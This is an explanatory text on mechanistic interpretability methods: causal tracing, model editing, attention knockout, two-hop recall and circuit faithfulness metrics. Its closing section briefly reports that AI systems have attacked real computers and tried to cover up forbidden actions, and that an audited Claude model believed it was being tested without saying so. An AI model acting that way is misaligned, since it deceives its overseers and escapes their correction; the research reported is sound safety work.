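Meng and colleagues concluded that middle MLP layers recall the subject's properties at its last token, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. If they had measured only the MLP layers, they would have found the recall step but not how a vector at "Needle" affects the word after "downtown". Measuring only attention would have led them to place the important step at the end of the prompt, because attention had so little effect at the subject.

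### Why a successful edit doesn't show where a fact was

If an MLP layer stores a fact, rewriting that layer should change the fact. Meng and colleagues tested this with an editing method called ROME. Let $k_*$ be the list of a layer's coefficients at the last token of "Space Needle", and let the columns of $W$ be the layer's value vectors, so that the layer writes $W k_*$. (The paper calls the whole list a "key", which differs from the key of a single memory.) ROME finds an output $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris" and replaces $W$ with

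$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top} k_*}.$$

Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C$ describes which coefficients tend to occur together in ordinary text, and including it limits the damage to other facts. On a standard set of questions, the edited model gave the requested answer 99.8% of the time.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) showed in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that a successful edit doesn't confirm that tracing found where a fact is stored. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each one at nine layers. If editing works by overwriting the stored fact, it should work best where tracing finds the fact. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13. At most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in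 success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But the result also held for other editing methods and for a measure of whether edits carried over to paraphrases. Tracing was most informative when the editing task resembled tracing, with the model given a noisy subject and trained to produce the true answer. Even then, it explained only about 3% more of the variance.

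Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that an edit to one layer can override what several others have contributed. Causal tracing finds activations that carry information about the answer, whereas editing finds weights that can change it. Researchers who edited only one MLP layer and saw the answer change from "Seattle" to "Paris" could wrongly conclude that this layer had stored "Seattle".

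A more recent method compares attribution graphs from before and after a model is edited. *Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) edited Gemma 2 2B to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome and found that the features that disappeared were concentrated at the last position, in layers 15 to 25. For a set of 24 edits, the researchers then took the highest-ranked features that had appeared and activated them in the unedited model. This raised the new answer's logit by about 10, compared with about 6 for the same number of features chosen by their influence in the graph. The two ways of choosing features worked about equally well for suppressing the old answer.

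These features respond to the edit, but for the reason Hase and colleagues give, that doesn't show that the model originally stored the fact in them. The edit also made the transcoder less accurate on the edited fact, with a median drop of about 0.3 in the replacement score.

### Blocking attention to "Beats Music"

Causal tracing locates information but doesn't show when it moves. Geva and colleagues addressed this in their 2023 study, the source of the Beats Music example, using 1,209 queries that GPT-2 answers correctly and 1,199 that GPT-J answers correctly.

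Their first tool, attention knockout, prevents one position from attending to another. The researchers set the score for that pair to minus infinity before the softmax in every head of a layer, which made the attention weight zero. They did this for windows of nine neighbouring layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J.

Blocking attention from the last position, "by", to the subject tokens in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other earlier positions, which express the relation "is owned by", lowered it by 35–45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers than the first effect. The last position therefore receives information about the relation before information about the subject. This order held for differently worded queries.

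A small drop after a knockout is weak evidence that a link doesn't matter. Suppose researchers block the link from "by" to "Music" in layers 25 to 33. Information about the company may have reached "by" earlier, in layer 20, or indirectly, through "owned". Blocking several layers at once reduces this leakage but doesn't eliminate it.

Knockout also increases attention to the remaining positions, because their weights must still sum to one. If a head gave the subject 0.6 of its attention, every other position now gets 2.5 times as much as before. Some of the damage may come from that extra attention.

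### Enrichment and extraction

Geva and colleagues decoded the residual stream at "Music" into its 50 highest-scoring tokens to find out what information is there by the time "by" attends to it. They counted how many of these tokens appeared in a list of less common words from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For "Iron Man", the top tokens at layer 40 of GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". At the subject's last token, the average share of tokens on the list rose through the layers to nearly 50%, compared with 4.1% when they decoded the average of the subject's token embeddings in GPT-2.

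The researchers call this process enrichment. To find its source, they zeroed the outputs of either the MLP or the attention sublayers at the subject's last token for ten consecutive layers, a method called sublayer knockout. Removing early MLP sublayers lowered the share of related words at layer 40 by about 88%, compared with less than 30% for attention sublayers.

An attention-only study would therefore find little of importance at "Music" in the early layers. The MLP layers bring up many facts about the subject before the model has used the relation. The same vector has to work for both "is owned by" and "was founded in", so the model must still select the answer later.

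Geva and colleagues next examined each layer's output at the last position and counted an "extraction event" whenever its top-scoring token was the model's final answer. In GPT-2, at least one attention layer had an extraction event for 68.2% of queries, and at least one MLP layer had one for 31.3%. Blocking attention to the subject cut the rate for attention layers to 30.2%, and blocking attention to the relation cut it to 31.5%.

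When an attention layer extracted the answer, that answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so the heads weren't simply copying the top token from the subject position. Decoding only what the MLP layers had built at "Music" would have given no reason to pick out the answer.

For 30.2% of extraction events in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, the weights of some head were enough to map one of the subject's tokens to the answer. This suggests that attention weights store part of some facts. The MLP layers still matter, because the extraction rate fell by up to half when the researchers gave the attention layers the subject's vectors from early in the model, before enrichment.

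Early MLP layers enrich the subject's representation at its last token, the relation reaches the prompt's last position, and attention heads then extract the answer from the enriched subject. The evidence for the order of these steps is strong because it comes from interventions, but the evidence for what each vector contains is weaker because it depends on the logit lens.

### Adding up separate contributions

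In the three-step account, the relation helps the heads choose the right attribute. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found that heads often don't choose. They studied prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, and split each head's direct contribution to a token's logit by the position the head attends to:

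$$\text{DE}_{h,j}(t) = \frac{A_{ij}\; w_t \cdot (W_{OV}\, x_j)}{\sigma}.$$

Here $j$ is the attended position, $i$ is the last position, and $w_t$ and $\sigma$ mean the same as in direct logit attribution. The researchers call a head a subject head if the subject's tokens supply more than ten times as much support for the answer as the relation's tokens, a relation head if the reverse is true, and a mixed head otherwise.

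Subject heads write facts about the subject whether or not those facts fit the relation in the prompt. For the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still promotes "basketball". Relation heads promote many countries, mostly regardless of the subject. MLP layers at the last position also promote many countries by similar amounts.

The right answer ranks first because it is the only one that both sources support, so no component has to identify the country of the Colosseum. Suppose the subject heads add 2 to the logits of "Italy" and "Rome", while the relation heads and MLP layers add 2 to those of "Italy" and "Spain". "Italy" then gets 4 in total, while "Rome" and "Spain" get 2 each.

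Across all 106 prompts, subject heads supplied 18% of the answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP layers 30%, leaving out several components that lowered it. When Chughtai and colleagues ablated only the direct path from each group to the logits, the importance of the groups varied widely from one relation to another:

| Relation | Subject heads | Relation heads | Mixed heads | MLP layers |
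|---|---|---|---|---|
| plays the sport of | +17% | +254% | +346% | +483% |
| is in the country of | +250% | +710% | +375% | +207% |
| has the primary macronutrient of | +191% | +11% | +69% | +189% |

The figures measure the increase in loss. Studying only attention would miss the largest contribution on the sports prompts. Studying only the MLP layers would reveal support for sports or countries in general, but nothing that favours the correct one.

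The choice of metric can hide the same contributions. If researchers measured the logit of "Italy" minus the logit of "Spain", anything that raises all countries' logits equally would cancel out. Chughtai and colleagues make this criticism of the circuit for the task with two names. The difference between the logits of "Mary" and "John" shows how the model picks between the names, but not why it predicts a name at all. The extraction test would usually miss these contributions too, because an MLP layer that raises every country's logit equally will seldom have the right country as its top token.

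Both accounts include enrichment and heads that read the enriched subject, but they differ on how much the relation controls that reading. Chughtai and colleagues found only a few subject heads whose attention to the subject depended on the relation in an interpretable way, all for facts about countries. This is good evidence that heads often extract facts other than the one requested. It is weaker evidence about models in general, because the dataset was small and the boundaries between types of head are somewhat arbitrary, as the researchers acknowledge.

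Larger models may also work differently. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, one head attended only to the relation and still favoured "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. When the researchers blocked attention from the relation tokens to the subject, the head no longer favoured the right sport. Information about the player had first moved to the relation tokens, and the head read it from there. Attention knockout can miss this kind of indirect route, and splitting a head's output by attended position would wrongly credit the player's information to the relation.

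### Differences between model families

Nearly all of this evidence comes from GPT-2, GPT-J and Pythia. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the main tests on 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The DeepSeek models were smaller Qwen- or Llama-based models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

When the researchers restored activations at the subject's last token, early MLP layers had the largest effects in GPT and Llama models, as in earlier work. In Qwen models and the DeepSeek models derived from them, early attention layers also had large effects. Holding layers at their noisy values gave a different picture. These are the reductions in the restored effect when the researchers did this to the layers where each model's effects were most concentrated:

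| Model | Attention | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 48 blocks | 31% | 70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | about 0% | 84% |

By this measure, MLP layers dominate in all four. The researchers then set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero and counted how many of the top 50 tokens were related to the subject. Removing early attention layers greatly reduced this count in most Qwen models.

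Choe and colleagues trust the last test more because information can bypass a blocked attention layer. Restoring only one position probably contributes too, since heads at that position still read noisy tokens at other positions. Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen models concentrate factual recall in early attention layers.

The evidence better supports the weaker claim that Qwen models need both the early attention heads and the MLP layers. If the early heads write something that the MLP layers then use, restoring the heads' output will help, and disabling either part will do damage. Path patching could cut the link between the two, but none of the three tests does this. A researcher who tested only attention or only MLP layers in Qwen would find a large effect and could mistake that part for the whole mechanism.

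A model's family is not a reliable guide either. Llama 3.2 3B depended on early attention in the final test, and one DeepSeek model derived from Qwen gave inconsistent results. Differences in MLP size, number of heads, attention type and vocabulary did not explain the pattern. It also persisted when every subject was a single token, so heads joining the pieces of a long name can't be the only cause.

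Choe and colleagues suggest that methods for editing facts in Qwen should target attention. This needs to be tested by making the edits, because localisation predicted editing success poorly in GPT-J.

### Questions that need two facts

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to identify John Lennon and then Yoko Ono. If it identifies Lennon only in a late layer, it may already be past the layers that could have retrieved his spouse.

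Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied such two-hop queries in six Llama and Pythia models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They removed queries that a model could answer without the song title or without the words "the performer of", since these might not require both steps. They decoded vectors with Patchscopes, which inserts a vector into another prompt in place of a word. That prompt contains a few short descriptions of well-known things, so the model continues by describing whatever the vector represents.

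Patchscopes found the intermediate answer, or bridge, at the last token of "Imagine" in 41–78% of cases, mostly in early layers. It found the final answer at the last position in 71–86% of the queries that the models answered correctly, usually in later layers. Attention knockout and two decoding tests indicated that the information moved from that token to the last position mainly in the middle layers.

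When the six models answered correctly, the answer was the top token in MLP outputs at the last position more often than in attention outputs. In Llama 2 13B, this happened in 68.5% of cases for MLP layers and 28.8% for attention. The result for single facts in GPT-2 was the reverse, although part of the difference may come from the models themselves. Looking only at the MLP layers would suggest that the model looks up Yoko Ono at the end of the prompt, but wouldn't show where Lennon came from. The transfer is visible in the attention layers, but they don't show either of the lookups that MLP layers seem to support.

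If failures happen because the bridge appears too late, it should appear later on failed queries. The evidence is mixed. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly and at layer 11.9 when it failed. Three other models showed smaller delays, and in the remaining two the bridge appeared slightly earlier on failed queries.

The researchers tested the idea more directly with back-patching:

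1. Choose a query that the model gets wrong even though it answers both single questions correctly.
2. Run the query and save the vector at one position in a later layer.
3. Run the same query again, insert the saved vector at the same position in an earlier layer, and let the model continue from there.

The inserted vector passes through some of the layers a second time, with no new information added. For 32–66% of the failed queries, depending on the model and position, at least one pair of layers produced the right answer.

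This shows that the model often contains the knowledge needed to answer and that a second pass can retrieve it. But a question counts as a success if any pair of layers works, and a 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs. Some successes may occur only because the patch happened to disrupt a wrong answer. Nobody knows in advance which pair to use, so Biran and colleagues present back-patching as a tool for analysis rather than a practical way to answer questions.

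A controlled experiment supports their explanation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an 8-layer transformer on invented facts. The training data included every fact on its own but only some facts in two-hop questions. The model learned to answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had appeared in two-hop training, whether or not the first one had. If the second fact had appeared only on its own, the model almost always failed.

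The bridge formed correctly by layer 5 in both cases, but the problem was in the layers above. When the model learned a single fact, its lower layers found the answer and its upper layers only had to turn it into an output, so the upper layers never learned to use that fact as a second step. Training them on those facts, with internal vectors as input in place of words, greatly improved the results.

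Running the model's layers twice with shared weights also worked. The second pass can then use everything the first pass computed, much as in back-patching. *Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (2026) studies how later loops redirect two-hop retrieval in the Ouro models, which are larger models with this looped design. It also mentions earlier work in which letting lower layers attend to higher ones improved multi-hop answers.

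The order of steps is less clear in longer chains. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied Patchscopes to questions with two, three and four hops. With two hops, the bridge became readable before the answer, as Biran and colleagues had found. With four hops in Llama 3 8B, the final answer became readable at the last position at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge became readable at the subject, at layer 5.6. Liu and colleagues propose that early MLP layers recall many loosely related candidates at several positions, and that later attention layers select among them.

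This counts against a strict rule that each hop must finish before the next begins. It doesn't show that the model can answer without the bridges, because a vector can contain the right answer before the model has computed anything that favors it. The only requirement for the four-hop questions was that the model answered them and each of their single facts correctly, so some of the answers may have been easy to guess from the wording.

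Two-hop questions can be hard even when the prompt supplies both facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave models three people's birth years, three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, and a question about a birth year. No model reliably beat the 33.3% accuracy of random guessing, even with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text.

In all these tests, the model must answer immediately. Biran and colleagues expect that asking a model to write out its steps would work far better than back-patching. Once the model has written "John Lennon", the name enters the bottom layer as tokens, and the early MLP layers can enrich it like any other subject.

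## Checking that a traced path is the one the model uses

A path can pass one test and fail another. In the work on factual recall, one test located nearly all of the effect in Qwen's MLP layers, and another located much of it in the early attention layers. Before saying that a model uses a path, a researcher has to decide what the path should be able to do and which test would show that.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

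Researchers judge a proposed circuit by three properties:

- **Faithfulness:** the circuit on its own does what the full model does. Żukowska and colleagues allow a small loss of performance, up to a chosen tolerance. They also say that the performance measure should differ from the one that selected the edges.
- **Completeness:** the circuit contains everything the model uses for the behaviour. Removing any set of its components should then have the same effect on the circuit as on the full model.
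- **Minimality:** every component matters. For each one, there must be some situation, perhaps with other components already gone, in which removing it changes the result.

Suppose heads A and B both write the answer, and either one is enough for the later layers to produce it. A circuit with only head A is faithful but not complete, because removing A destroys the circuit's answer but not the model's. A circuit with both heads is complete, and it passes the minimality test because each head matters once the other is removed. If the test removed only one component at a time, both heads would look unnecessary.

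Checking every possible set of components is impractical, so many researchers use a test of completeness that needs less computation. They run the model without the circuit and see whether the rest can still do the task. In the example, the circuit with only head A would fail this test, because head B still gives the answer.

### Scoring faithfulness

For the task with two names, the usual score is the circuit's lead for the right name as a percentage of the full model's lead:

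$$\frac{\text{lead in the circuit}}{\text{lead in the full model}} \times 100.$$

Wang and colleagues' circuit scored 87%, so it kept about 3.1 logits of the model's 3.56-logit lead. The MIB benchmark subtracts the lead that remains when every component is ablated from both the circuit's lead and the full model's lead before dividing. Suppose the full model's lead is 4, the circuit's is 3, and the fully ablated model's is 1. The circuit scores 3/4 = 75% without the subtraction and (3 − 1)/(4 − 1) = 67% with it. If the fully ablated model's lead were −1 instead, the MIB score would be (3 + 1)/(4 + 1) = 80%.

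A score above 100% is not better than 100%, and often means that the circuit leaves out components that oppose the answer.

The result also depends on whether you average across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's lead by the model's. Suppose the model's lead is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 0.5. Averaging the leads first gives 1.75/2.05, or about 85%. Dividing first gives 75% and 500%, which average to about 288%.

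### How the choice of ablation changes the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the names circuit again with small changes to the method:

| Change to the original test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges outside the circuit instead of whole components | Higher |
| Use values from single counterfactual prompts instead of an average | Lower, clearly so only for whole components |
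| Ignore which token positions the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Average over more counterfactual prompts | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Higher |

Depending on the combination, scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%. The version closest to the original hypothesis, with edges at specific positions, had a median well over 100%. Scores also varied widely between prompts, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. So a circuit can have a good average score and still behave quite differently from the model on many prompts.

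Zero ablation can even give a different circuit than replacing activations with their values from another prompt. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer whose weights come from a compiler, so its algorithm is known. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its heads has a direct edge from the input but uses only the token positions from it. Replacing that edge's signal with its value from another prompt changes nothing, because the positions are the same in both prompts, but setting it to zero removes the positions and breaks the model.

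The edge therefore belongs in the circuit under zero ablation but not under counterfactual ablation. An earlier comparison used the zero-ablation circuit as the ground truth, but the three search methods it tested used counterfactual ablation or an approximation to it, so their results seemed to contain mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the counterfactual circuit as the ground truth and scored edges in all three methods, each method recovered it perfectly.

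Mean ablation would also keep these positions, which are the same in every prompt. In the names task, it can preserve the information that the next word should be a name. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include the decision to predict a name, and mean ablation if that decision should be taken as given.

Newer results confirm that the choice of ablation matters. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran the search algorithm ACDC on the names task several times, changing only the order in which it tested the heads of each layer. The circuits had 353 edges on average and an accuracy of 91% with counterfactual ablation, compared with 2,195 edges and 88% with zero ablation at the same threshold.

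Broader conclusions can be more stable than lists of edges. Li and Subramani compared circuits across tasks using zero ablation, and their conclusions still held when they repeated the comparison with mean ablation.

### Four checks, in order

The checks below start with the cheapest. A failure at any of them is informative.

1. **Block the path.** Replace what it carries with counterfactual values and leave the rest of the model alone. If the behaviour survives, either the path doesn't matter on these prompts or another route has compensated. Repeating the test with later components frozen helps to tell these apart.
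2. **Run the path alone.** Give it the original prompt and give everything else counterfactual values. A low score suggests that the path lacks an input, such as whatever directs a head's attention. A score far above 100% suggests that it lacks components that oppose the answer.
3. **Alter an intermediate value and predict the result.** If a path to "Austin" runs through a representation of Texas, replacing that representation with one of California should produce "Sacramento". If "Austin" merely becomes less likely, the intervention may have done general damage. If nothing changes, later components may be reading a different copy of the information.
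4. **Try new prompts.** Use different wording and subjects, and include prompts on which the path should be inactive. A path that works only with the original wording may depend on the template. One that matters on every prompt probably does something more general than its label suggests.

Denoising the circuit is an easier variant of the second check. Miller and colleagues warn that the original values can then reach the output through edges outside the circuit, so the circuit can pass even if it lacks some of the edges it needs.

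An Anthropic study of multiple-choice questions is an example of the third check. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on 129 two-option questions. Accuracy was 100%, but it fell to 48.1% when a sentence before the question suggested that the user would do harm with the answer. Tracing the attention scores showed that "harm detection" features on the key side interacted with "refusal" features on the query side, lowering attention to the correct option.

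If that explanation is right, suppressing the refusal signal should restore the correct answers. Goel and colleagues suppressed a single refusal feature, and accuracy rose to 93%. This is much stronger evidence than a drop in performance would be, because random damage seldom makes a model more accurate. They call the work preliminary, and it covers only one model and one kind of question.

It also helps to run the same procedure on a network with random weights. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point out that many methods, including causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of such networks. The title refers to a brain-scanning study that found apparent responses to social situations in a dead fish because the analysis had not corrected for the large number of comparisons. If a search finds an equally convincing circuit in a random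 network, the circuit found in the trained network is weak evidence of how that network works.

### Interventions that open a new route

An intervention can produce exactly the predicted change through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 when the right name is "Mary" and −1 when it is "John", but no later component reads it. Later layers read the second coordinate, and each unit of it adds 3 logits to Mary's lead. But on ordinary prompts the second coordinate is always 0, so Mary's lead of 2 logits comes from elsewhere in the model.

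The activation is (1, 0) on the original prompt and (−1, 0) on the counterfactual. Replacing the whole activation changes nothing, since no component reads the first coordinate. But a researcher might replace only the part of the activation that lies along the diagonal direction (1, 1). The result is

$$(1, 0) - (1, 1) = (0, -1).$$

The second coordinate is now −1, a value it never has on ordinary prompts. Mary's lead falls from 2 to −1, and the model answers "John". The intervention has used the unread coordinate to switch on a normally inactive one, which makes it look as if the diagonal direction stores the name. A search for the direction with the largest effect could easily choose this diagonal.

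Makelov, Lange and Nanda described this problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023) and called the result an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied that their definition of an illusion is too broad, because some intuitive and desirable explanations also meet it. They attributed the illusions reported in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions.

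Two simple checks would have exposed the toy example, whichever side is right about the definition. One is to replace the whole activation and see whether the effect disappears. The other is to compare the altered activation with activations from ordinary prompts, where the second coordinate is never −1.

### Consistency across prompts and specificity to a task

A path can pass a test on its own task even if we can learn little about that task from it. Li and Subramani measured two further properties of circuits. A circuit is consistent if most of its parts recur across examples, and specific if it matters more for its own task than circuits for other tasks do.

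They studied the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, as well as Qwen3 4B. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, the task with two names, a multiple-choice question about colours, and easy and hard science questions. They scored components with either EAP-IG or relevance patching, a similar method with a different backward pass, and selected the top 10% for each of 1,000 examples per task. The task's circuit consisted of the components selected in at least half of the examples. They then did the same for single MLP neurons.

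The specificity test set a circuit's outputs to zero and measured accuracy on new examples. The specificity gap is the accuracy drop from removing the task's own circuit minus the average drop from removing the other five.

| | Heads and MLP layers | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task circuit, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| The same, relevance patching | 78.4% | 4.5% |
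| Specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, relevance patching | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits of whole components were consistent across examples but hardly specific, whereas circuits of neurons were specific but varied between examples. Circuits of sparse autoencoder features, which Li and Subramani tested only in Gemma 2 2B, behaved much like the neuron circuits.

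The circuits differed more between methods than between tasks. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, on a scale from 0 (no shared components) to 1 (identical circuits). The circuits that EAP-IG and relevance patching found for the same task overlapped by only 0.23.

Whole components have low specificity partly because MLP layers are large. In the Gemma models, the EAP-IG circuits consisted almost entirely of MLP layers. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, so an example's circuit has about 23. The model has only 26 MLP layers, and removing most of them would damage performance on almost any task.

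The study also removed whole components rather than individual edges, so it would not detect a difference between two tasks that use the same MLP layers but connect them differently or activate different memories in them. The results are therefore good evidence against treating a list of heads and MLP layers as an explanation of one task, but weaker evidence against treating a complete path as one.

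### Many circuits for one behaviour

A circuit that passes the usual tests may be one of many that do. Chen and colleagues looked for circuits in GPT-2 that still work when every other edge is set to zero. After finding one, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges.

For the task with two names, Chen and colleagues found one circuit of 1,158 edges and another of 1,289. Both gave the right name every time, but they shared only 96 edges. Chen and colleagues describe this overlap as close to chance. It is very small, though roughly twice the 46 or so edges that two random sets of these sizes would share. Over 20 searches, the circuits averaged 99.6% accuracy, but only 11 edges appeared in every circuit, out of 7,382 that appeared in at least one.

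When many small contributions add up, two circuits that share no edges can produce the same answer. For example, if four edges add 1, 2, 3 and 4 logits to the right answer's lead, the first and fourth together add 5, and so do the second and third. A large model has far more combinations, and any that gives the right answer a large enough lead will produce it.

Chen and colleagues conclude that many circuits support the task during normal operation, unlike backups, which become active only after damage. The evidence for this last step is weaker, because their searches show that each set of edges is enough to perform the task when the rest of the model is silenced, not that the intact model relies on it.

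Their completeness test gives a reason for doubt. When they removed the first circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, even though the remaining model still contained 93% of the second circuit's edges. Either the few edges the circuits share are essential to both, or the second circuit works only when most of the model is switched off.

The smallest circuit they found has three edges, which run from the input to the first MLP layer, from there to the value input of one late head, and from that head to the output. This circuit alone predicts the right name 86.7% of the time. The head is one of the two that Wang and colleagues had found to lower the logit of the name they attend to.

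A likely explanation is that the head's query and key receive no information in this circuit, so the head attends equally to every position. "John" appears twice in the prompt and "Mary" once, so the head suppresses "John" more, and "Mary" scores higher. In the full model, the same head suppresses the correct answer. If this explanation is correct, the three-edge circuit is another path that the intervention created.

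Removing any one of the three edges breaks the chain, but the full model's accuracy stayed at 99.8% or higher. Removing any two lowered it to about 31%, which a single chain can't explain.

The number of different circuits also depends on how demanding the requirements on them are. Using another search method, Chen and colleagues compared circuits trained only to choose the right one of two names, an easy requirement, with circuits trained to reproduce the model's probabilities for every token. The least similar pair overlapped by 6% in the first group and 34% in the second.

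These results make the phrase "the circuit for" a behaviour misleading unless someone has ruled out alternatives. "A circuit that keeps 87% of the lead under mean ablation on these prompts" is clumsier but accurate. Méloux and colleagues go further and recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, stating its uncertainty and comparing it with explicit rival explanations.

### Is complete tracing worth its cost?

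Barez and colleagues distinguish an "ambitious" approach to interpretability, which aims for complete mechanistic understanding, from a "pragmatic" one, which judges methods by their results on safety-related tasks.

The argument for complete understanding is that testing behaviour can't cover every situation. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, points out that the only way to discover a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, is to come across it. Looking inside models might let researchers block all jailbreaks systematically and determine what dangerous knowledge a model has. A tool that answers one question on a known set of prompts can't support claims about all jailbreaks or all of a model's dangerous knowledge.

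Some researchers also think complete understanding may be easier than it seemed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay presented as a working hypothesis, Cammarata argues that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. An early image model had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer, but after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons there were easy to interpret. If language models are similar, researchers could trace paths through the model's own neurons without training a substitute such as a transcoder.

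In a LessWrong reply in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which prompts such tests use. The original reason for studying models' internals was to anticipate their behaviour in unexpected situations. Descriptions of neurons that are good on ordinary text may not hold in those situations. Even if the descriptions of single neurons were accurate, researchers would still have to trace how the neurons combine.

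The two best-known industrial teams have moved towards partial tools. Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it had given up the goal of complete reverse-engineering. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) recommend trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, steering (adding a direction to the residual stream), probing and reading the model's written reasoning. They recommend more complex methods only when those fail, and say this approach has already proved more promising.

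Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim mainly at fully understanding models' mechanisms, but now gives more weight to work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitors that read only the text may miss more. Another is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to know what a model was representing when it acted, and they can't wait for a complete account of its circuits.

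One partial tool translates activations into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and a second to rebuild the activation from the description. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

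The training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than truthful descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their findings with other methods. These tools still need causal checks, but each check tests a single claim rather than a map of the whole model.

For decisions about current models, the pragmatic side has the better case. Complete tracing often stops at error nodes, and a circuit that passes the standard tests may not be the only one that does. But partial tools don't provide the guarantee that Amodei hopes for. The study of harmful multiple-choice questions suggests a compromise of tracing only the step a decision depends on and testing it thoroughly.

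### When a probe or a single ablation is enough

A probe is enough when the question is whether information is present. A probe that flags toxic messages, for example, only has to recognise them reliably in new text, including text written to evade it. Nobody needs to know which heads and MLP layers produced the signal. But the probe can't show that the model uses the information, and it may stop working after further training.

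A single ablation is enough to test whether a behaviour depends on a component under a particular replacement. If zeroing a head on 500 varied prompts destroys one ability and leaves others intact, the original model depends on that head for that ability. A small effect is harder to interpret, because a backup component may have taken over. Someone deciding whether to delete a head to save computation can ignore this problem, since only the model's performance without the head matters.

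Researchers need to trace a path when their question is about how information moves through the model. A probe might find "Texas" in the middle layers of a model that answers "Austin", but the model could have memorised the answer and represented the state separately. Replacing the representation of Texas with one of California can show whether the model uses the state to produce its answer, provided the replacement doesn't create a path the model wouldn't otherwise use.
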